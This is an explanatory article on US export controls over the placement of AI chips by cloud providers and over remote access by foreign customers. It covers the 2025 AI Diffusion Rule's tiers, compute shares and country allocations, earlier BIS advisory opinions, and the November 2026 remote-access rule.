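# Limits on where cloud providers place AI chips and on who may use them remotely

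## What do these rules limit, and why could a restricted company rent chips it could not buy?

United States export-control policy includes limits on where cloud providers place AI chips and who may use them remotely. AI chips are processors that developers use in large numbers to train and run AI models. In October 2022, the US government began restricting sales of the most advanced chips, mainly to keep them from foreign military and intelligence services, especially China's.

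Cloud providers buy AI chips, install them in data centres around the world and rent out their computing power, or compute, to customers who may be in another country. A government can control this business by limiting where providers place their chips or which foreign customers may use them. The United States adopted limits on placement in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced, and limits on foreign customers in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

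### How a customer in one country uses chips in another

A data centre holds thousands of chips together with their power supply, cooling and network links, and the provider sells time on them. The customer sends its programs and data to the provider's machines over the internet and receives the results. Using chips over a network without possessing them is called remote access. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, defines it similarly. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the bill covers access by a foreign person through a network "from a location other than where the item is physically located", if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious security or foreign-policy risk.

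Export officials are most concerned about the use of chips to train AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, briefly describes training in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the published text of the AI Diffusion Rule. A model is a program made of mathematical operations, and numbers called weights determine how heavily the result of each operation counts. Before training, the program's outputs are largely meaningless. Developers feed it large quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the weights, and the outputs gradually improve. Training the most advanced models takes a large cluster of chips.

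The developer doesn't need to be near the cluster for any of these steps. The developer sends code and data over the network and downloads the finished weights, which are files, the same way. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, judged rented compute more than sufficient for training frontier models, for intelligence analysis and for most commercial needs. Tan's exceptions are applications such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, where the user still needs the physical chip. A company that only wants to train models therefore loses little by renting chips, if a provider will rent to it.

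### What counts as an export, and which buyers need a licence

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require a seller to obtain a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places or recipients. BIS can refuse the licence and can penalise a seller that ships without one.

The definition of "export" in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) begins with "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". It also covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. CustomsMobile's *§ 734.14* reproduces the definition of a "reexport", which is chiefly a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. BIS also controls transfers within a foreign country. American jurisdiction can therefore still apply to a chip long after it has left the United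 States. But each of these definitions mainly covers items that move, and a company can rent a chip without moving it.

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends partly on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the one that matters most for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The State Department's list of embargoed countries determines membership, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. China is in the group, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that China includes Hong Kong for export purposes. The chip rules usually name Macau separately, alongside D:5.

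A Chinese company can get around a test based on destination alone by setting up a subsidiary in a country outside the group and ordering chips from there. BIS cited credible public reports of Chinese companies that had done so. In 2023 the bureau added a headquarters test for advanced chips, which requires a licence anywhere in the world if the recipient has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The current rules also apply this test to the recipient's ultimate parent company, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is treated as a Beijing company.

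Such a subsidiary would also find it hard to get a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, if the exporter meets a list of conditions, but it keeps a presumption of denial when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a site outside China. Since January 2026, a Chinese company has therefore had a better chance of a licence for an H200 delivered to Shanghai than for one delivered to its subsidiary in Singapore.

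### How the rules measure compute

The regulations use total processing performance (TPP) to compare chips of different makes and to add up their computing power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes TPP as a measure of the number of operations a chip can perform per second. The formula also accounts for the size of the numbers involved, multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used for training, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

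BIS has used TPP to decide which chips to control since October 2023. Its earlier criteria included how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia had designed special models for China to stay under that limit. CSET explains that BIS dropped this criterion and now considers TPP, performance density and whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

TPP adds up across chips, so a regulator can also apply it to a whole data centre, a customer's rented cluster or a country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) puts the threshold in the November 2026 rule at 12 million TPP, the combined performance of about 760 H100s. Because TPP measures capacity and not time, a cluster has the same TPP whether the customer rents it for a day or a year.

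### Why BIS did not treat rental as an export

The legal position on renting goes back to an exchange of letters that began in October 2008, when a company asked BIS how the regulations applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, an older method of pooling many scattered machines. The company described customers who stored data or ran programs on its machines, and said a provider could not see which application a customer was running. BIS replied with an advisory opinion, a letter that interprets the regulations for one set of facts, and warned that other facts might lead to other obligations.

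BIS (2009) concluded that "the service of providing computational capacity" was not subject to the regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. In the bureau's view, a provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. If the provider sends the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals and instructions on how to use the service, that delivery is an export.

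BIS also said that when a foreign customer takes its computing output out of the country, the provider is not normally the exporter, because the customer receives the main benefit of the export. The letter predates modern AI training by several years, but by the same reasoning, the provider would not be the exporter when a customer trains a model and downloads its weights.

At that time the regulations already limited remote use in one way. A licence exception let companies ship certain computers abroad, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not gain access to them in person or over a network. This condition made sense only for a particular computer with identifiable users. BIS decided that it did not apply to a cloud service in which a customer's work may run on any of many machines and nobody can tell which one.

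The opinion left two restrictions in place. A US person still needed a licence for any service, including cloud computing, that the person knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, but a provider that does not have to ask who its customers are, and cannot see what they run, will seldom have it. Treasury Department sanctions also continued to apply, under separate rules.

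Five years later another company asked about online shops in which users run an application on the seller's server instead of downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) followed the bureau's earlier view. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported, though BIS allowed that technology might be. The company had also asked about a class of encryption software that can require a licence when the recipient is a foreign government. BIS answered that foreign governments could use that software on a server in the United States without a licence. DeButts (2014) counted this as the bureau's third opinion on cloud services and thought it completed the bureau's guidance on how providers could lawfully serve users abroad.

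Neither letter mentions AI chips, but the distinction they draw between receiving an item and using it also applied to those chips. Cloud companies built their compliance systems on that distinction and, according to Wise (2026), had relied on it for nearly twenty years.

### The result for a Chinese company

If a company in Shanghai orders 1,000 H100s for delivery there, the seller needs a licence because of the destination. If the company's Singapore subsidiary places the order, the seller needs a licence because of the headquarters test. But until November 2026, BIS enforced no general licence requirement for selling the same chips to an Indonesian company with no Chinese parent for use in a Jakarta data centre. The Indonesian company could then rent all 1,000 chips to the company in Shanghai. On the 2009 reasoning, the rental was not an export because the chips never left Jakarta.

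*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* states that, before the November 2026 rule, US export controls generally did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the same chips would have required a licence.

In 2025 guidance summarised by Baker McKenzie, BIS warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support military-intelligence or mass-destruction weapons work in D:5 countries or Macau. A provider in that situation might already need a licence to rent out its chips under older catch-all provisions, which apply to otherwise uncontrolled dealings when they serve prohibited purposes. The reach of those provisions is disputed. Morrison Foerster call the November 2026 rule's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "significant but contestable".

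BIS could also have closed much of the gap abroad without reinterpreting what counts as an export. Tan points out that the bureau had the power to attach conditions on remote use to the licences under which chips leave the United States, but historically did not use it. Data centres inside the United States are harder to regulate. When an American chip company sells to a data-centre operator in Texas, no export occurs at any stage, even if the operator has a foreign parent, and BIS has few means of controlling whom the operator then serves. Tan wrote in May 2026 that Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips in data centres both abroad and in the United States.

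### Four things a rule can limit

Rules on cloud providers differ in what they count. The table applies four kinds of limit to an imaginary American provider that owns 100,000 identical chips. The numbers are invented, and the actual rules state their limits in TPP or percentages.

| What the rule limits | Example | US rule of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's share at home | The provider must keep at least 60,000 of its chips in the United States | AI Diffusion Rule |
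| The provider's share in one foreign country | It may place at most 10,000 of its chips in Malaysia | AI Diffusion Rule |
| A country's total | Malaysia may receive at most 40,000 chips, whoever owns them | AI Diffusion Rule |
| The customer | The provider needs a licence to rent more than 500 chips to a company headquartered in China | November 2026 rule |

A cap on one provider's share in a country does not cap the country's total. Under the share in the table, ten providers of equal size could together place 100,000 chips in Malaysia, and a provider that built more at home could build more there too. A country total, or country allocation, does not grow with the number or size of providers, so once buyers have used up the 40,000 chips, the next one gets none. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from an Indian defence institute, describes the AI Diffusion Rule's allocations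 as fixed amounts of TPP, graded by country.

The two US rules also had different aims. The AI Diffusion Rule was partly meant to keep the industry in America and in trusted countries. The Biden White House's fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential "that we do not offshore this critical technology". When BIS (2026) announced the November 2026 rule, it gave the narrower aim of stopping companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

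A rule that a provider must keep a share of its AI chips in its home country is often called a residency requirement. It can be confused with data-residency laws, which govern where data is stored. A bank required to store its customers' records inside the country, for example, could comply using ordinary servers with no AI chips. A residency requirement for compute governs where the chips are, regardless of where the data on them comes from, so a provider could store every customer's records in the customer's own country and still have too many AI chips abroad.

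## What shares did the 2025 US rule set, and how would they have worked?

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a cloud provider from the United States or one of 18 allies could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. In return, it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI compute in those 19 countries and place no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. A provider headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least 50 per cent there.

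BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. A few days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so no provider had to meet the shares. We can therefore judge how they would have worked only from the rule's text and calculations based on it.

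### The three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed this requirement for favoured destinations. Commentators call the groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3. Tier 1 was the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's client alert *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the drafters judged that these governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies". Companies based in Tier 1 could keep buying chips for use there with few restrictions.

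Tier 3 was Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, including China and Russia. BIS kept its presumption against granting licences for them. Every country outside Tiers 1 and 3 fell into Tier 2. The headquarters test applied to all three tiers, so an Indian company's data centre in Germany did not get Tier 1 treatment.

### Which providers had to keep to the shares

The shares applied only to universal validated end users. A validated end user is a buyer that BIS has approved in advance, so its suppliers don't need a licence for each shipment. BIS had created this status for data centres in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule split it into universal and national status. A company with its headquarters in Tier 1 could apply for universal status, which covered data centres anywhere outside Tier 3 with one authorisation. National status required a separate authorisation for each country.

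Gibson Dunn describes national status as the route for companies from Tier 2. But according to BIS's own questions and answers, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the status would have been open "with certain limitations" to companies from anywhere outside Tier 3, which would have included American ones.

No provider had to seek universal status. An American company without it could still have built in Norway or Japan under the exception for Tier 1. It could also have applied for ordinary licences to build in Tier 2, but it would have needed to apply separately for each country, and its chips would have counted against that country's fixed ceiling. Universal status was therefore the practical choice for a provider that wanted large data centres in many Tier 2 countries, but it would have required the provider to keep to the shares.

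To hold the status, a provider also had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a data centre in a new location, and 60 days before it moved chips from one country to another. Its data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standard the US government applies to cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. The server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The provider had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips from companies based in D:5 countries or Macau.

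### What counted, and when

BIS worded the shares as ceilings in the guidelines that validated end users had to certify they would follow. Outside Tier 1, a universal validated end user "cannot transfer or install more than 25%" of its total AI computing power, or more than 7 per cent in any single country. One headquartered in the United States could not place more than 50 per cent outside the country. The better-known minimums of 75 and 50 per cent come from BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the press release accompanying the rule.

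A provider's total was the combined TPP of the advanced AI chips it owned, at home and abroad. The total excluded ordinary servers and AI chips too weak for the strictest entry on the control list. Because the unit was TPP, a new chip with twice the performance of an H100 counted as two H100s.

Each chip counted towards its owner's total. If an American provider ran a data centre in Brazil with another company's chips, those chips counted towards the other company's total. The provider could not avoid the guidelines altogether by running chips it did not own, because BIS (2025) required an operator in that position to hold universal status too.

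BIS added a company's chips to those of "all its subsidiary and parent entities", so a provider could not exclude its foreign data centres from the total by moving them into a subsidiary. Pooling could also help a provider, because a parent company's chips in the United States raised the total and therefore the number of chips that made up 7 per cent. The rule is less clear about sister companies, which share a parent but do not own each other. Its definition of private-sector buyers expressly includes "other subsidiaries of the same parent", but the paragraph on shares has no such phrase.

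The rule sets measurement dates only for the 50 per cent share, which BIS would have checked on 1 February and 1 August each year, when providers had to report. The words "transfer or install" suggest that the 25 and 7 per cent limits would have been tested each time a provider moved or installed chips. On that reading, a provider could have let its American share fall below half in April if it restored the share by 1 August, but it could not have exceeded 7 per cent in Malaysia, even briefly.

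In its February and August reports, the provider had to account for its chips at each facility, again including those of its parents and subsidiaries. It had to state how many chips of each type it had bought, moved and installed, their total compute, and how many it had lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale. Chips shipped but not yet installed also counted. Another part of the rule required validated end users to submit inventories by 15 January and 15 July, so a provider would apparently have filed four reports a year.

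According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice on the codes that exporters enter in customs filings, the provider was responsible for staying within the geographic limits. An exporter such as Nvidia would not have had to work out its customer's shares before shipping. The provider had to keep records for five years. BIS could inspect them and could revoke the provider's status in one country or worldwide.

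### A provider with a million chips

Suppose an American provider owns 1,000,000 H100s, so its share of chips equals its share of TPP. It must keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It may place at most 250,000 outside Tier 1, with no more than 70,000 in any one of those countries. Three countries at the limit would hold 210,000 chips, so the provider needs at least four Tier 2 countries to place all 250,000. For example, it could put 70,000 each in Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates, and 40,000 in Brazil.

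The provider could put the remaining 250,000 chips in the United States or any of the Tier 1 allies. The rule set no per-country share within Tier 1, so all 250,000 could go in Norway. If the provider built nothing in Tier 2, it could put 500,000 in Norway.

Suppose demand grows in Malaysia, where the provider is already at its limit, and it wants to install another 7,000 chips there. It would then have 77,000 chips in Malaysia, and its total would have to be 1,100,000 for those to make up 7 per cent. It must therefore add 100,000 chips, with 7,000 in Malaysia and 93,000 elsewhere. Each chip added in a country at the limit requires about 13 more in other countries.

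The other limits would have restricted where those 93,000 could go. If the provider had also reached its limits of 25 and 50 per cent, at least 50,000 would have had to go to the United States, and at most 18,000 to other Tier 2 countries. The rest could have gone to Tier 1 allies. A provider that could not find the power or land for 50,000 more chips in the United States would also have had to delay its 7,000 in Malaysia, regardless of demand.

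Replacing old chips would have raised a similar problem. If the provider swapped its 70,000 chips in Malaysia for the same number of a model twice as fast, the country's share would rise to about 13 per cent. Retiring chips at home could also leave the provider below the required US share. If it switched off 100,000 old chips in the United States, the country would hold 400,000 of its remaining 900,000 chips, or 44 per cent. The provider would then have to install new chips at home or remove some abroad before the next reporting date.

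### The limits on countries and smaller buyers

Buyers without validated status would have faced limits in absolute amounts of TPP. The main limit was a single allocation for each Tier 2 country, covering 2025 to 2027. BIS would have approved most licence applications for a country until the chips it had licensed for that country since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. After that it would have refused applications.

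A government could as much as double its country's allocation, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving assurances to the US government. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country on its website. To stop companies from reserving capacity they might not use, BIS required a purchase order with each application and said it would generally license no more than the quantity ordered.

Small orders needed no licence. Under an exception for low processing performance, a buyer outside Tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS counted a whole corporate group as one buyer, so a company could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. An exporter had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

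National validated end users had a separate cap for each country where BIS had authorised them, and each cap rose every quarter until 2027. The table converts the main limits into H100s, counting each H100 as 15,800 TPP.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
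| Country allocation with full government assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, last quarter of 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 |
| The same, last quarter of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The national caps were high compared with the 7 per cent share. In the third quarter of 2025, a national validated end user could have held about 80,000 H100s in one country, while the American provider with 1,000,000 chips could have held 70,000. By 2027, an Emirati company with national status could have had 320,000 in the United Arab Emirates. An American provider with universal status would have needed about 4.6 million chips worldwide to place as many there.

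Universal status would have been even less useful to a small provider. A company with 20,000 chips could have put only 1,400 of them in any one Tier 2 country. That is fewer than a buyer with no special status could have received in a year under the exception for small orders.

### Why the shares did not cap any country

Each provider's 7 per cent was a share of its own total, so the chips of several providers could add up in one country. If five American companies each owned 1,000,000 chips, each could place 70,000 in Malaysia, for a total of 350,000, or seven times the country's allocation of 50,000.

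The allocation would not have stopped this, because it applied only to chips that BIS licensed shipment by shipment. BIS said in its Q&A that chips sent to universal or national validated end users would not count against the allocation, and in its press release that small orders would not count. Malaysia could therefore have had 350,000 chips from the five providers, its own 50,000 under licences, up to 320,000 more from each national validated end user by 2027, and any number of small orders. The rule did not cap the total, but BIS kept the right to require a licence when a universal validated end user moved chips into a particular country.

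The 7 per cent share limited only how far a provider could concentrate its foreign business in one Tier 2 country, which gave providers a reason to spread their data centres among several.

### What the shares were for

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said in the press release that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described a balance between protecting national security and sharing the technology's benefits with partners. The shares directly served the aim Sullivan described, since a provider that met them would have at least three-quarters of its compute in Tier 1.

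The law firm Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export regulations for a requirement about where a company keeps its computing power. Export rules usually restrict what leaves the country, but this one also required a company that wanted to build abroad to keep a certain amount of its computing power at home. The firm compared this requirement with the government's efforts to bring more chip manufacturing to the United States.

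Officials also wanted to keep Tier 2 countries behind the frontier of AI development. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, described the intended gap as at least a generation. The rule placed the frontier at models trained with 10^26 operations, about ten times as many as for models such as GPT-4. BIS chose the caps for national validated end users to maintain this gap. According to Gibson Dunn, the caps correspond to clusters about 12 months behind the size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need.

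The 7 per cent share had no such link to the frontier. A provider that ran its 70,000 H100s in Malaysia as one cluster, at 40 per cent of their rated speed, could have performed 10^26 operations in about six weeks, and a larger provider could have built a larger cluster. BIS relied instead on a separate condition of validated status, which barred the most advanced training in Tier 2 without BIS's permission.

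### Objections to the shares

Nvidia and other companies opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Opponents argued on commercial grounds that restricting so many countries would weaken American industry's market position, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. They said buyers who could not get enough American technology would turn to other suppliers, who would use the business to catch up.

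This argument is stronger against the country allocations than against the shares. Once a country had used its allocation, BIS would have refused further licences, and a buyer without validated status would have had to look elsewhere or keep to small orders. The shares were less restrictive because customers in that country could still have rented from any universal validated end user that was below its 7 per cent limit. Providers could also have made room for more chips abroad by building at home. They would have run out of room only where demand in one country grew much faster than their total compute.

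The shares put American companies at a disadvantage to some of their competitors, because only American companies had to keep half their compute in their home country. A French or Japanese provider with universal status had to meet the limits of 25 and 7 per cent, but it could have kept all its chips outside its home country as long as three-quarters were in Tier 1. The US government imposed the home-country requirement deliberately, because it wanted AI infrastructure in the United States, but the requirement left American providers less free than foreign ones to follow their customers.

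Other objections concerned the list of countries, which divided the European Union. Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden were in Tier 1, and the other 17 members were not. Gibson Dunn places Cyprus in Tier 3 because it belongs to Country Group D:5. An American provider with 1,000,000 chips could have put 250,000 in Germany and still placed the full quarter it was allowed in Tier 2, but it could have put no more than 70,000 in Poland.

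Gibson Dunn also points out that Tier 2 combined close allies, including NATO members and Israel, with countries that US officials regard as likely routes for evasion. According to the firm, the US government believed that none of these countries had yet adopted controls on chips and computing power like those in Tier 1. That gives a reason for the list, and the offer of a larger allocation gave governments an incentive to change their laws. But assurances from a government would have raised only the country allocation. The 7 per cent share would have stayed the same unless BIS moved the country into Tier 1.

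Biden administration officials did not claim that the numbers were ideal. On a call with reporters on 13 January 2025, covered by Export Compliance Daily, Raimondo said that "this is very hard, and no rule is perfect". She said her department had "taken pains" to consult industry and lawmakers, and Sullivan said that agencies had worked on the restrictions for eight months. Raimondo expected the next administration to make changes after the 120-day comment period. The rule had received 67 public comments when that period ended, according to BIS (2025).

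### How the rule ended

In January 2025, Gibson Dunn advised clients to prepare for the rule, expecting the Trump administration to keep much of it. In May the administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule. GAO, the audit office of Congress, dates the press release to 12 May, while law firms give 13 May. According to Reed Smith (2025), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the bureau not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

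BIS's reasons overlapped with the industry's. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It also complained that "downgrading" dozens of countries "to second-tier status" would harm diplomatic relations, according to Kharon, a company that analyses sanctions and trade risks. In the reported passages, BIS objected to the rule as a whole and did not address the sizes of the shares.

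The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet open to review, because BIS had not taken the formal steps to repeal anything. But GAO also found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the act, and that BIS had never submitted it to Congress.

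BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 through its new rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and most of its exceptions. Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept an exception for companies that handle chips during manufacture and storage, and a provision that extends US jurisdiction to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going.

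## Can a limit on location stop a customer who connects from elsewhere?

A limit on location restricts where a provider installs its chips, but customers can use those chips remotely wherever they are installed. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a provider could have met every limit on the share of its chips in each location while renting tens of thousands of chips to a Chinese company. In the same rule, BIS put separate conditions on cloud customers, but these mainly covered training the largest AI models and did not restrict most other rentals.

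### The same rental in three places

Suppose a Beijing company has a subsidiary in Singapore that wants to use 30,000 H100s. Under the headquarters test, an exporter would need a licence to sell the subsidiary these chips, so it rents them from an American provider that owns 1,000,000. The provider could offer chips in Texas, Norway or Malaysia. The table shows what each kind of limit would do on its own. Under the customer rule in the last column, a provider needs a licence to rent a large cluster to any company with a Chinese parent.

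| Location of the chips | Provider's shares | Country allocation | Customer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Allow the rental, and the chips count towards the US minimum | None for the United States | Requires a licence, if the rule covers data centres in the United States |
| Norway | Allow the rental, and the chips count towards the Tier 1 minimum | None for Tier 1 | Requires a licence |
| Malaysia | Allow the rental if the provider has no more than 70,000 chips there | Does not count a universal validated end user's chips | Requires a licence |

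If the chips were in Texas, the rental could even have helped the provider expand abroad. If the provider had bought 30,000 new chips for this customer, its total would have risen to 1,030,000. Seven per cent of that is 72,100, so the provider could have had 2,100 more chips than before in each Tier 2 country.

If the chips were in Norway, they would count toward the half that an American provider could place abroad, whether the customer was a Norwegian hospital or someone connecting from another country.

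The shares matter most in Malaysia, where 30,000 chips are three-sevenths of the provider's limit. A provider already at the limit could not install more chips there for a new customer, but it could let contracts with Malaysian companies expire and rent the same chips to the Singapore subsidiary. No chip would move, so the provider's share in Malaysia would stay at 7 per cent.

If a Malaysian company owned the 30,000 chips and had bought them under ordinary licences, they would take up three-fifths of Malaysia's allocation of 50,000. But BIS would count the chips when it licensed them, and renting them to someone else later would not change the count.

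US law also had controls based on how chips were used rather than where they were located. Under 2025 guidance from BIS, an exporter might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider that it knew would train models for weapons or military-intelligence work. The guidance applied equally to providers in Norway and Malaysia, but an exporter would seldom know that much about a provider's future customers.

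In January 2026, BIS published a rule in the Federal Register on licences for chip exports to China. The rule limited shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. It also required the buyer to screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

### What limits on location can do indirectly

Limits on location can still make misuse harder, for example by keeping more chips with operators that BIS has checked. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a validated end user could not have ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies. It had to tell BIS about joint ventures with Chinese companies and report all but the smallest Chinese shareholdings. It also could not let people who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces enter its data centres unescorted. These rules would have made it hard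 for a Chinese company to secretly control such an operator or remove its chips, but the company could still have become a customer.

The checks would have made a customer rule easier to enforce, because every validated end user had to investigate its users and keep records. But BIS required customer lists only from national validated end users, with the application and then twice a year. So it would have received regular lists from an Emirati company with national status, but not from an American provider with universal status. National applicants also had to explain how they would prove that their chips had stayed in the approved country. One method was to time signals to nearby servers, which locates the chips but gives no information about the customer.

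Limits on location can also reduce the capacity that foreign operators have to rent out. This argument is strongest for small operators. A buyer relying on the exception for small orders could have received about 1,700 H100s a year. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips would need almost five years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount BIS used to mark the frontier of AI training. A Chinese company that rented one year's supply therefore could not have trained a frontier model in a reasonable time.

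The argument is weaker for larger operators. A country with an allocation of 50,000 H100s could have had a single cluster of 30,000, and the Chinese company could have outbid local customers to rent it. If that cluster was full, the company could have tried operators in other Tier 2 countries, or an American provider with far more chips at home. A limit on foreign capacity would probably have raised the price of renting abroad and shifted some demand to the United States.

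The case for limits on location is stronger when the danger is seizure or theft, because a thief or a foreign government needs access to the place where the chips are. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, observed that companies tend to build where power is cheap and governments offer incentives. Harithas argued that those governments may not share American priorities and cannot easily be kept out of Beijing's reach. A cap on the share of a provider's compute in each country limits the possible loss. If Malaysia's government seized every chip that the American provider had there, it would take at most 7 per cent of the provider's compute.

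That could still be 70,000 H100s, and several providers could each lose as many. BIS therefore also required validated end users to have procedures against seizure and tampering. Limiting the share offers less protection against the theft of model weights, since hackers can copy files over a network from another continent. None of these measures affects a customer who pays to use the chips remotely.

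The last argument is that the United States gains leverage if most advanced chips are on its soil or belong to American companies. Washington can later tighten the terms on which foreigners use them, and it can offer foreign governments more chips in return for cooperation. According to the White House fact sheet, governments could double their allocations by aligning their policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with those of the United States.

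This kind of leverage is useful only if the government uses it. A provider could keep 90 per cent of its chips in Texas and rent them all to Chinese companies until a law or regulation stopped it. The shares would have kept chips where the US government had the most physical control but where export law gave BIS the least authority over rentals.

### Customers in a country that has reached its limit

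Remote access also weakens location limits in the opposite direction. If an American provider has reached its limit on chips in Malaysia, a Malaysian company can rent some of the provider's chips in Norway or Texas. The 7 per cent share would have restricted the compute hosted in Malaysia more than the compute Malaysians used.

BIS intended customers to have this option. It wrote in the rule's introduction that a strategy based on physical location would allow "continued global access to the capabilities of even the most advanced AI models". The rule put no new restrictions on using models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. So a Malaysian bank could have used an American model running in Texas without anyone exporting a chip or a copy of the model.

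Some customers need chips nearby. Long distances add a fraction of a second to each exchange, which hardly affects training but can disrupt a spoken conversation. Data-residency laws may require a hospital to process its records in its own country. BIS accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. According to the White House fact sheet, the country allocation would leave enough technology to serve foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses.

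A country also loses control when its companies depend on chips elsewhere. Malaysia's government can inspect and tax a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and can order it to keep serving local hospitals in an emergency. It has no such powers over a data centre in Texas, where the US government could order the provider to cut off Malaysian customers.

### The 2025 rule's conditions on cloud customers

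To restrict remote users, BIS needed conditions that applied to the customer. It based most of them on 4E091, a new entry in the list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Such models are called controlled models here.

A validated end user could not train a controlled model for a customer headquartered outside Tier 1 without BIS's permission. The ban covered training "in whole or in part", so a customer could not lawfully avoid it by dividing the work among several approved providers. It had no exception for chips in Tier 1, so on its wording, an American provider with universal status could not have trained a controlled model for the Singapore subsidiary even in Texas. The provider would have accepted this restriction on its American data centres in return for permission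 to build abroad.

The same paragraph explicitly allowed validated end users to rent out chips for inference (running a finished model). They could also sell access to models through an API. BIS added that it would prohibit these services only if equivalent restrictions applied to computing resources in the United States. A Chinese company could therefore have rented 30,000 chips in Malaysia from a validated end user to run a chatbot for millions of people.

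Another condition applied to all uses, including inference. Validated end users had to ensure that their chips did not support military or intelligence bodies from D:5 countries or Macau, or activities such as unlawful surveillance. The condition would have excluded the Chinese army as a customer, but not an ordinary Chinese internet company.

Companies in Tier 1 could also receive chips from abroad without validated status, under a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The buyer had to certify that it would not rent the chips to customers from outside Tier 1 for training controlled models. The certificate covered any customer whose location, headquarters or ultimate parent was outside Tier 1. The ban that applied to validated end users referred only to the customer's headquarters. If a Beijing company's subsidiary had its own headquarters in Germany, the certificate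 clearly covered it, but a validated end user could have argued that the ban did not.

Each buyer signed the certificate once. The exception's reporting paragraph required the exporter to send it to BIS only if the buyer was receiving at least 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The exception for small orders had a different certificate, in which the buyer made a general promise to respect the bans on certain uses and users but no specific promise about cloud customers. The rule set no standard condition on rental for ordinary licences, though BIS could write one into each licence.

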